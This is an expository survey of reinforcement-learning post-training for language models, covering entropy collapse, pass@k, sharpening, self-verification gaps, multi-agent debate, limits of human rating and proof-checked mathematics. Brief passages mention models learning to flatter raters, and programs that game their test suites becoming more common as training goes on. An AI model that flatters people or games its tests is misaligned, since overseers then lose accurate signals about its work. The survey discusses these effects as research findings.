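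Cui and colleagues tested eleven models from four families. They found that entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, and that the models made 76% of their eventual gains in the same period. The formula gives a similar figure of 78% for a 73% fall in entropy, if we assume that entropy starts at 0.5 nats and ends at zero. With constants fitted to the first 36 updates, the formula predicted scores over the next 200 to within about 1%.

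Entropy falls because training usually rewards what the model already tends to do. If an update adjusts the scores behind each token's probability directly, *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the change in entropy as approximately

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log π, π × A),

where η is the step size, π is a token's probability, A is its advantage, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Rewarding a likely token therefore lowers entropy, and rewarding an unlikely one can raise it. Wu and colleagues give an example with two answers, in which the update multiplies the odds of the correct one by nine. If the correct answer starts at 10%, it rises to 50% and entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1. If it starts at 50%, it rises to 90% and entropy falls back to 0.469 bits.

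Some loss of entropy comes simply from being right more often. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the highest entropy a model can have at a given success rate. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outputs and only one is correct. A model that succeeds half the time can have up to 6 bits of entropy, but one that always succeeds has none. If 100 of the outputs are correct, a model that always succeeds can still have up to 6.6 bits.

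### Keeping entropy up

The ceiling in Cui's formula applies to ordinary training, and changing the algorithm can raise it. Cui and colleagues developed KL-Cov, which limits changes to the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in a training library's documentation, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares rollouts for the same question. Replacing GRPO with KL-Cov raised the average score on seven maths tests from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion weights, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion.

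*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Entrocraft, a method that controls entropy by choosing which rollouts to learn from. It ignores successful rollouts when entropy is below a target range and failed ones when entropy is above it. Models tend to be more confident in their successful rollouts, so learning only from failures spreads probability out again. A fixed target became unstable after about 200,000 training samples, and lowering the target gradually worked best.

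They trained a model with 4 billion weights on up to 400,000 samples. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, including for Clip-Cov, another method from Cui and colleagues.

| Method | MATH-500 after 100,000 | MATH-500 after 400,000 | AIME 2025 after 100,000 | AIME 2025 after 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2 | 76.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 76.5 | 77.5 | 10.9 | 15.0 |
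| GRPO with Entrocraft | 76.9 | 79.9 | 13.1 | 16.2 |

Plain GRPO gained almost nothing from the last 300,000 samples, while Entrocraft kept improving. The gains are still small for four times as much training.

But more entropy isn't always better. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that performance fell both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the model scored 71% on MATH-500. A run with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 updates, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit.

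Entropy per token can also be a misleading measure of how varied a model's answers are. Wu and colleagues found that after one long training run, a model's average token entropy had risen from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, while the entropy of its final answers had fallen from 1.30 to 0.66. Its answers varied less even though each next token was less predictable. Policy entropy is therefore a useful warning sign, but not every improvement has to reduce it.

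### Do trained models solve new problems?

A model can score higher without becoming able to solve any new problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never the other. Its average accuracy rises from 10% to 50%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both.

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, to measure how far reward training moves a model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reward-trained versions in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32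 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training had made existing solutions more common. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did expand the range of problems it could solve. Low entropy explained only part of the narrowing, because making the trained model's outputs random enough to match the base model's entropy didn't close the gap.

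A model given many attempts at a problem can get the answer right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting a given answer within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 questions they checked. Their programming results are also good evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

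NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) challenged the view that reward training only makes a model's existing solutions more common. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 updates on maths, code, science and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt, especially in areas where the base model was weak.

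Wu and colleagues tested two versions of that model, with up to 16,384 attempts per problem on some tasks. The second version and the base model both solved 2,388 problems, while 48 were solved only by the trained model and 175 only by the base model. On a graph-colouring puzzle, training raised accuracy from 12% to 96% with one attempt, but both models reached 100% with 2,048. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%.

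These counts partly support both sides. Training added some problems to those solved but removed more than three times as many. Losses exceeded gains for every model in Wu's overall comparison, though only slightly for the models with 14 billion weights. Some changes could be due to chance, because a problem solved once in thousands of attempts might go unsolved if the test were repeated.

### Building new skills from old ones

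Artificial tasks let researchers control what a model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up functions that change strings of letters, for example by reversing or repeating them. They then hid the definitions and used pass/fail rewards to train the model to predict the functions' outputs.

Yuan and colleagues found that training a model on single functions didn't teach it to combine them. When the training included problems that combined two functions, the model also improved on longer combinations it had never seen. On combinations of three or more, its lead over the starting model persisted even at large k, when each model gets many attempts per problem. The skill carried over to a number puzzle, as long as the model already knew the basic operations. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts didn't produce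 the same improvement. Yuan and colleagues think earlier studies found no new abilities partly because those studies tested problems that the base models could already solve.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. It learned rules for shortening strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing long strings to a given letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. The starting model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts. After reward training, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

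It did this by combining rules, for instance by replacing "bae" directly with "a". These combined steps overtook single ones after about 12,500 updates. A model that imitated its own successes also invented shortcuts, but most were invalid. Imitation copies everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes that happened to do no harm, whereas reward training also discourages steps that are more common in failures. The model's new ability was partly compression, though, because the token limit ruled out solutions that used only the rules it already knew.

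Other experiments found narrower gains. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a language model to solve arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or both. Reward training on harder problems brought the models taught one method to about 50–60% accuracy. The model taught both reached at least 95% by learning which method suited each problem, but no new method appeared. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate maths skills rarely combined them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models did combine coding skills, but their success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

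The choice of training problems probably explains much of this disagreement. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of maths problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reward training. A model also needs some initial success. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% with reward training alone. Training first on worked examples of combined functions brought accuracy to 40–48%, and reward training then raised it to 50–61%.

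### Zero and nearly zero

Reward training can't reinforce an output whose probability is exactly zero, because the model never produces it. Language models give every output a nonzero probability unless their developers block some tokens.

In practice, a very small chance of success can be as bad as none, because the model learns nothing from a question if every rollout fails. But repeated failure doesn't prove that success is impossible. Wu and colleagues calculate that even after 8,192 failures in a row, the chance of success could be as high as about 0.037%, at 95% confidence.

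The difficulty is finding a rare solution, because once training finds one, repeated selection can quickly make it common. If its odds double each round, even a one-in-a-million solution passes 50% probability in 20 rounds.

Easier problems can remove that difficulty. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the solution about once in ten billion attempts. If shorter problems teach it to get each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the long problem in about 35% of attempts, even though it has never seen a solution to that problem. This works because the same weights produce the steps in both kinds of problem. An argument does not account for this effect if it treats every complete output as a separate item whose probability grows only when the model samples it.

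### Starting again from the improved model

The reward–divergence limit depends on the starting model, the spread of its rewards and how far training moves it. Cui's ceiling depends on the model, the data and the training method, and pass@k depends on the number of attempts. None of them limits what later models can do.

ProRL used this fact. It penalised the model during training for moving away from a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with the current model, which reset the penalty to zero.

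How much restarting helps depends on whether the model's outputs stay varied. Suppose each new model learns to reproduce the best-of-16 outputs of the one before. The second model's best of 16 is then equivalent to the first model's best of 256, and ten rounds achieve only what picking the best of about 10¹² outputs from the first model would. If the first model's rewards follow a bell curve, the total gain is about 7.1 of their standard deviations, just under the limit of 7.3 set by the final model's relative entropy of 26.7 nats to the first.

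Now suppose that after each round the rewards return to their original spread around the new average, perhaps because the improved model can try combinations that the old one practically never produced. Each round then adds 1.77 standard deviations, so ten rounds add 17.7. The first model would reach that level less than once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. The limit still holds in every round. It also holds for the whole process, because the relative entropy to the first model has grown to at least 156 nats.

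## What can a model learn from its own judgement, and what from an outside judge?

When a model picks the best of 16 of its own outputs, each round of selection can use only the information already in its weights. An outside judge, such as a person or a proof checker, can reject answers to which the model assigns high probability.

### Sharpening

Models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use "sharpening" to mean any process that moves a model's probability towards the answers it already rates highest. Like repeated voting, sharpening adds no information about the world, but it can make the information already in the model easier to use.

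The simplest rating is the probability the model gives to a whole answer. This is easy to calculate for any given answer, but finding the most probable answer can be very hard. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A", ten endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After "B", one ending has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with "A" and ends up with a 6% answer. If it instead samples ten answers and keeps the most probable one, it finds the 36% answer almost 99% of the time.

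Training can then make the choice permanent. One method trains the model to imitate the answers it picked. Another uses the logarithm of the original model's probability as a reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from that model. The optimum raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. As β shrinks towards 0, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100%.

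Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with the average over questions of 1/(probability of the favourite answer). A favourite with a probability of 1% turns up about once in 100 samples. A few questions can dominate the average. If one question in 100 has a favourite with a one-in-a-million probability, it adds 10,000 to the average. Reward training that deliberately explores can sometimes avoid needing so many samples, when some answers reveal enough about others.

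Sharpening raises accuracy only if the model's most probable answers tend to be right. In tests of seven models on six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 answers was often more accurate than choosing the most probable token at each step. When the most probable answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model more likely to give it.

### The gap between generating and checking

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much accuracy a model gains by checking its own answers. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the answers the model keeps after checking, minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and it keeps 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The answers it keeps are right 0.48/(0.48 + 0.16) = 75% of the time, so the gap is 15 percentage points.

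They sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model check its own answers. On maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly every checking method. With some methods, the gap as a share of the remaining errors grew steadily with pretraining computation. The task mattered as much as model size, as these results for the Qwen-2 family show (accuracy in per cent, gaps in percentage points).

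| Weights | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

A model needs the same fact to check a trivia answer as to give it, so checking its own answer adds almost nothing. A completed sudoku is easy to check in principle, especially on the small 4 by 4 grids used in the tests, but only the largest models could check them well enough to benefit. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training data included examples of people checking maths, but not sudoku.

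They also had models check each other's work. A larger checker widened the gap, and a larger generator narrowed it, because its mistakes were harder to spot. Keeping only the answers that passed several different checks usually helped, which suggests the checks caught different errors.

### When self-judgement stops helping

Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, checking and retraining on school maths problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Some of the early gain came from the models learning to put their answers in the required format rather than from better reasoning. The models also became less likely to find a correct answer in many attempts, perhaps because they had rejected correct answers that looked unusual.

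Training past that point can make the model worse. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the R-Zero method for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion weights. One copy of the model writes maths questions, another answers each of them several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75% to 56%, so the model had lost some solutions as well as becoming less reliable overall. Five other methods showed the same rise and fall.

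These experiments used fairly small models, and a stronger model may be able to extract more from its own weights. But making the model larger didn't delay the levelling-off in Song's tests, and *When Updating Stops Being Learning* found that adding outside data at the plateau produced further gains.

### Debate among copies

Another way to use self-judgement is to have several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and try again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that under certain assumptions this leaves each copy's expected accuracy unchanged.

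In their model, a copy's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose five copies each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each gives the right answer 60% of the time. Every copy then adds the five answers it sees in the debate to its counts. On average three of these are right, so its chance of giving the right answer stays at (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), or 60%. That chance rises to 80% if all five answers happen to be right and falls to 30% if all five are wrong. Further rounds can bring the copies closer to agreement, but on average they don't make the right answer more likely.

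The proof assumes that the copies start with the same beliefs and treat every answer as equally good evidence. In an extension to copies with different beliefs, a suitable group average stays constant. In either version, the copies count answers without weighing the arguments for them. If copies can recognise a sound argument, they will switch to right answers more often than to wrong ones, and the result no longer holds. The proof therefore shows only that any benefit from debate has to come from judging the arguments.

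In the experiments, debate added little. Five copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights averaged 72.1% on seven tests when working alone. The best form of debate raised this to 73.8%, while a simple vote on their first answers raised it to 76.9%. On medical questions, debate did slightly better than voting when the copies had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

Choi and colleagues also tried an artificial version of debate in which a copy that gave the right answer had to keep it. After five rounds, accuracy was 83%, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate. This version needs someone who already knows the answers. Using the majority answer in place of the known one also helped, but was no more accurate than taking a majority vote without debate.

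### The human rater as a channel

Developers have long used people as outside judges, for example by asking them which of two answers is better. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats the rater as a communication channel with two stages, in which what the person wants becomes a judgement and the judgement becomes a signal, such as a click. By the data processing inequality, the signal can't carry more information about what the person wants than either stage lets through. If the rater can only choose between two buttons, each click carries at most one bit, however finely graded their opinion is.

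Suppose there are M equally likely things the person might want, each calling for a different response, and the signal carries at most C bits about which it is. After the signal, at least log₂ M − C bits of uncertainty remain. Someone could remove that uncertainty by saying whether the model's guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit, and naming the true target whenever it was wrong, which takes at most log₂ M bits. If the model is wrong a fraction e of the time, then

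log₂ M − C ≤ 1 + e log₂ M,

which rearranges to

e ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

Fano's inequality implies that a model with 4 bits of signal about 1,024 possible targets must be wrong at least half the time. The actual error rate can be much higher. If the signal consists of four perfect yes-no answers, for instance, it has only 16 possible values, so the model can respond correctly to at most 16 targets and is wrong at least 98% of the time. Reaching an error rate of 10% takes at least 8 bits for 1,024 targets and about 17 bits for a million.

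Cao's conclusion that collecting more ratings can't push the error below this minimum holds when each rating concerns a newly drawn target and the model has to respond after a single signal about it. But many things developers want from a model, such as not inventing facts, stay the same from one rating to the next, so information about them accumulates. If a rater's yes-no answers are wrong one time in ten, each answer carries at most 0.531 bits. Identifying one of 1,024 fixed targets is then possible but takes at least 19 answers.

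Cao also derives an upper bound on the error from the same capacity. The capacity term in that bound can be as large as √(C/2), with C in nats, however many ratings there are. When C is above 2 nats (2.9 bits), √(C/2) exceeds 1 and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Cao suggests that models learn to flatter people once they have learned everything useful from the ratings and start fitting the raters' quirks. This is plausible, but Cao doesn't measure any actual rater's capacity.

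### Can tools widen the channel?

Better ways of responding, such as written comments, let more information through the second stage, but no more than the rater has worked out. The first stage becomes the limit when the model is about as capable as its judge, and Yang and colleagues warn that human feedback may then stop being informative. A rater who picks the better of two answers 90% of the time provides 0.531 bits per comparison. If the answers become harder to judge and accuracy falls to 60%, each comparison provides 0.029 bits, so the model needs about 18 times as many comparisons to get the same amount of information.

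AI assistants can help by finding the step in an argument that most needs checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that human effort will still grow in proportion to the size of the task, because any meaningful check requires inspecting some fraction of the output. Trust in the assistant makes that fraction smaller, but learning how far to trust it takes experience, and the amount needed also grows with the size of the task.

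The assumption about fractions is too strong for some purposes. If at least 1% of the items in a large batch are faulty, a random sample of 300 will contain a faulty one at least 95% of the time, whether the batch has ten thousand items or ten million. But sampling doesn't work when one hidden mistake can ruin the whole thing, as in a proof or a bridge.

People can also hand the checking to AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) objects that someone then has to check the checker, and that where a person is accountable, the last check falls to a human reviewer with limited time. More accurate AI can make that reviewer's work harder, because people are especially likely to miss rare errors. A higher volume of work can also increase total errors even when each check is more accurate. If AI triples applications to a safety agency while better screening halves the error rate per application, harmful approvals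 rise by half.

An assistant can supply facts that the person lacks, but it can only supply information about what the person wants by inferring it from what people have already said or done. If a tired reviewer simply approves the assistant's verdict, the feedback contains only the assistant's opinion.

### Verifiers and their mistakes

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so its verdict doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. Such a checker can help the model learn without adding any Shannon information, as the rules of chess did in AlphaZero's training.

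*Verification with Transfer* (2026) analyses a learner whose only outside help is a checker that accepts or rejects complete answers. The learner's strategy amounts to an ordered list of candidates, which it submits until one passes. Checking is therefore much weaker than asking well-chosen yes-no questions. Ten such questions can identify one of 1,024 equally likely answers, but ten checks find it only about 1% of the time. However, the learner can use an accepted answer immediately.

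Real checkers also make mistakes. If a filter passes a fraction a of the right answers and a fraction b of the wrong ones, then

odds of being right after filtering = odds before × a/b.

The filter helps if a is greater than b and does harm if a is less than b. The negative gaps in Song's experiments show harm, because the model kept a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Even a good filter can leave mostly errors when the problems are hard. Suppose it passes every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 91% of the answers that pass are right, but if it is right 1% of the time, only 9% are.

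Repeated rounds of filtering and retraining help only if the checker's errors are random. If each wrong answer has a fresh 10% chance of passing in every round, and the model retrains on whatever passes, its accuracy rises from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. If the same tenth of the wrong answers passes every time, accuracy rises to 9% in the first round and stays there, because all the remaining wrong answers pass. A program that works only on the inputs in its test suite is an error of this second kind, and more training makes it more common.

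### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Mathematics offers the best evidence of what generating and checking can achieve together. Lean, a widely used proof checker, takes a theorem and its proof, written in a formal language, and checks every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they don't need to check the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or advanced about 9% of them. About 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026). Readers had to check the rest themselves. The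 day after posting the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026).

Some of the most important results have been checked in Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. That proof came with a Lean version. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, also with Lean versions. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found that proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed a day later.

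These proofs can't have been copied from the training data, because the problems were open. They show that a model can go well beyond what people have worked out when the problem is precise and a reliable check exists. We can't tell from them how much of this ability came from training against proof checkers and how much from pretraining on human mathematics. People also chose the problems, and a proof checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving.

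Earlier in the year, people had to contribute much more. *Complexity of Classical Acceleration for ℓ₁-Regularized PageRank* (2026), a paper on a method for ranking the nodes of a network, describes how a language model helped to write it. Over about two dozen exchanges, the model quickly produced candidate proofs and algebra. The human author chose the right statement to prove, insisted on the right measure of computing work and caught missing assumptions. A proof checker would have caught a gap in the argument, but it would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

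### When the judge must also improve

Zenil and colleagues distinguish systems that work without people from systems that are cut off from outside evidence. In an automated laboratory, a failed experiment can still show that the system was wrong. Human involvement doesn't guarantee correction, since a model learns little from a large collection of human-written text if the text repeats what it has already learned. The danger is in self-contained loops, where a rising score may mean only that the models increasingly agree with one another.

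They think the hard case is one where the judge must also improve. The rules of chess never need to change, but they define a single task. Broad self-improvement would need judges for new kinds of work, such as deciding which research project is promising. In science, a system may have to invent its own tests by choosing what to measure and which instruments to build.

A judge can improve if outcomes eventually show whether its verdicts were right, even if only some verdicts are checked. If an old judge is wrong 10% of the time and a new one 8%, telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 checked verdicts from each. Telling an error rate of 1% from one of 0.8% takes about 18,000 from each. As judges improve, confirming each further improvement therefore takes more outside evidence, though that evidence can be a shrinking share of all verdicts. It may also arrive slowly,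 because some research projects take years to succeed or fail.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review systems that try to improve themselves and find that these systems still depend on outside tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code but uses external benchmarks to decide which versions to keep. The newer Red Queen Gödel Machine develops its evaluators along with its agents, in limited periods so that the standard doesn't shift too fast. The review also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. A system can still confirm particular improvements by testing them.

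Its main proposal is that lasting self-improvement requires introspection, meaning that a system can simulate its own workings and use the simulation to guide its changes. That might help the system predict what a change would do, but the system would still need some standard for judging whether the result was better.

### Does an update carry real information?

Wang and colleagues propose a way to tell when a loop has run out of things to learn. After each round, they train a small language model on the text that the round produced. They then measure how much worse this model predicts the next round's text than the text it was trained on. If the small model fits perfectly, the difference is

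D(P_new||P_old) + H(P_new) − H(P_old),

where P_old and P_new are the distributions of text in the two rounds. They call this the learnable information gain.

In the R-Zero run, the measure reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six methods, it fell below Wang and colleagues' alarm level, a tenth of the first round's gain, one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping each method after two consecutive rounds below that level raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a point below the best result any stopping rule could have achieved. They date the start of R-Zero's decline to round 9, six rounds after the warning, but by their figures accuracy was already almost 5 points below its peak at round 8.

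The measure is useful as an alarm, but it detects novelty rather than truth, so a round of random symbols would score very high. It can also miss real progress. Suppose the old model gives four answers equally often, and after sharpening the new one always gives the correct answer. The relative entropy is 2 bits and the entropy falls by 2 bits, so the measured gain is zero even though accuracy has risen from 25% to 100%.

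*Verification with Transfer* treats every outside input that depends on the unknown answer as a separate call. It adds up how much each call reveals about that answer to a learner that remembers everything it has already seen, so random noise and repeated facts add nothing. The calculation needs a complete list of possible answers and their probabilities, which developers don't have for a real training run. In practice, they can test the model before and after an update on problems whose answers came from another source.
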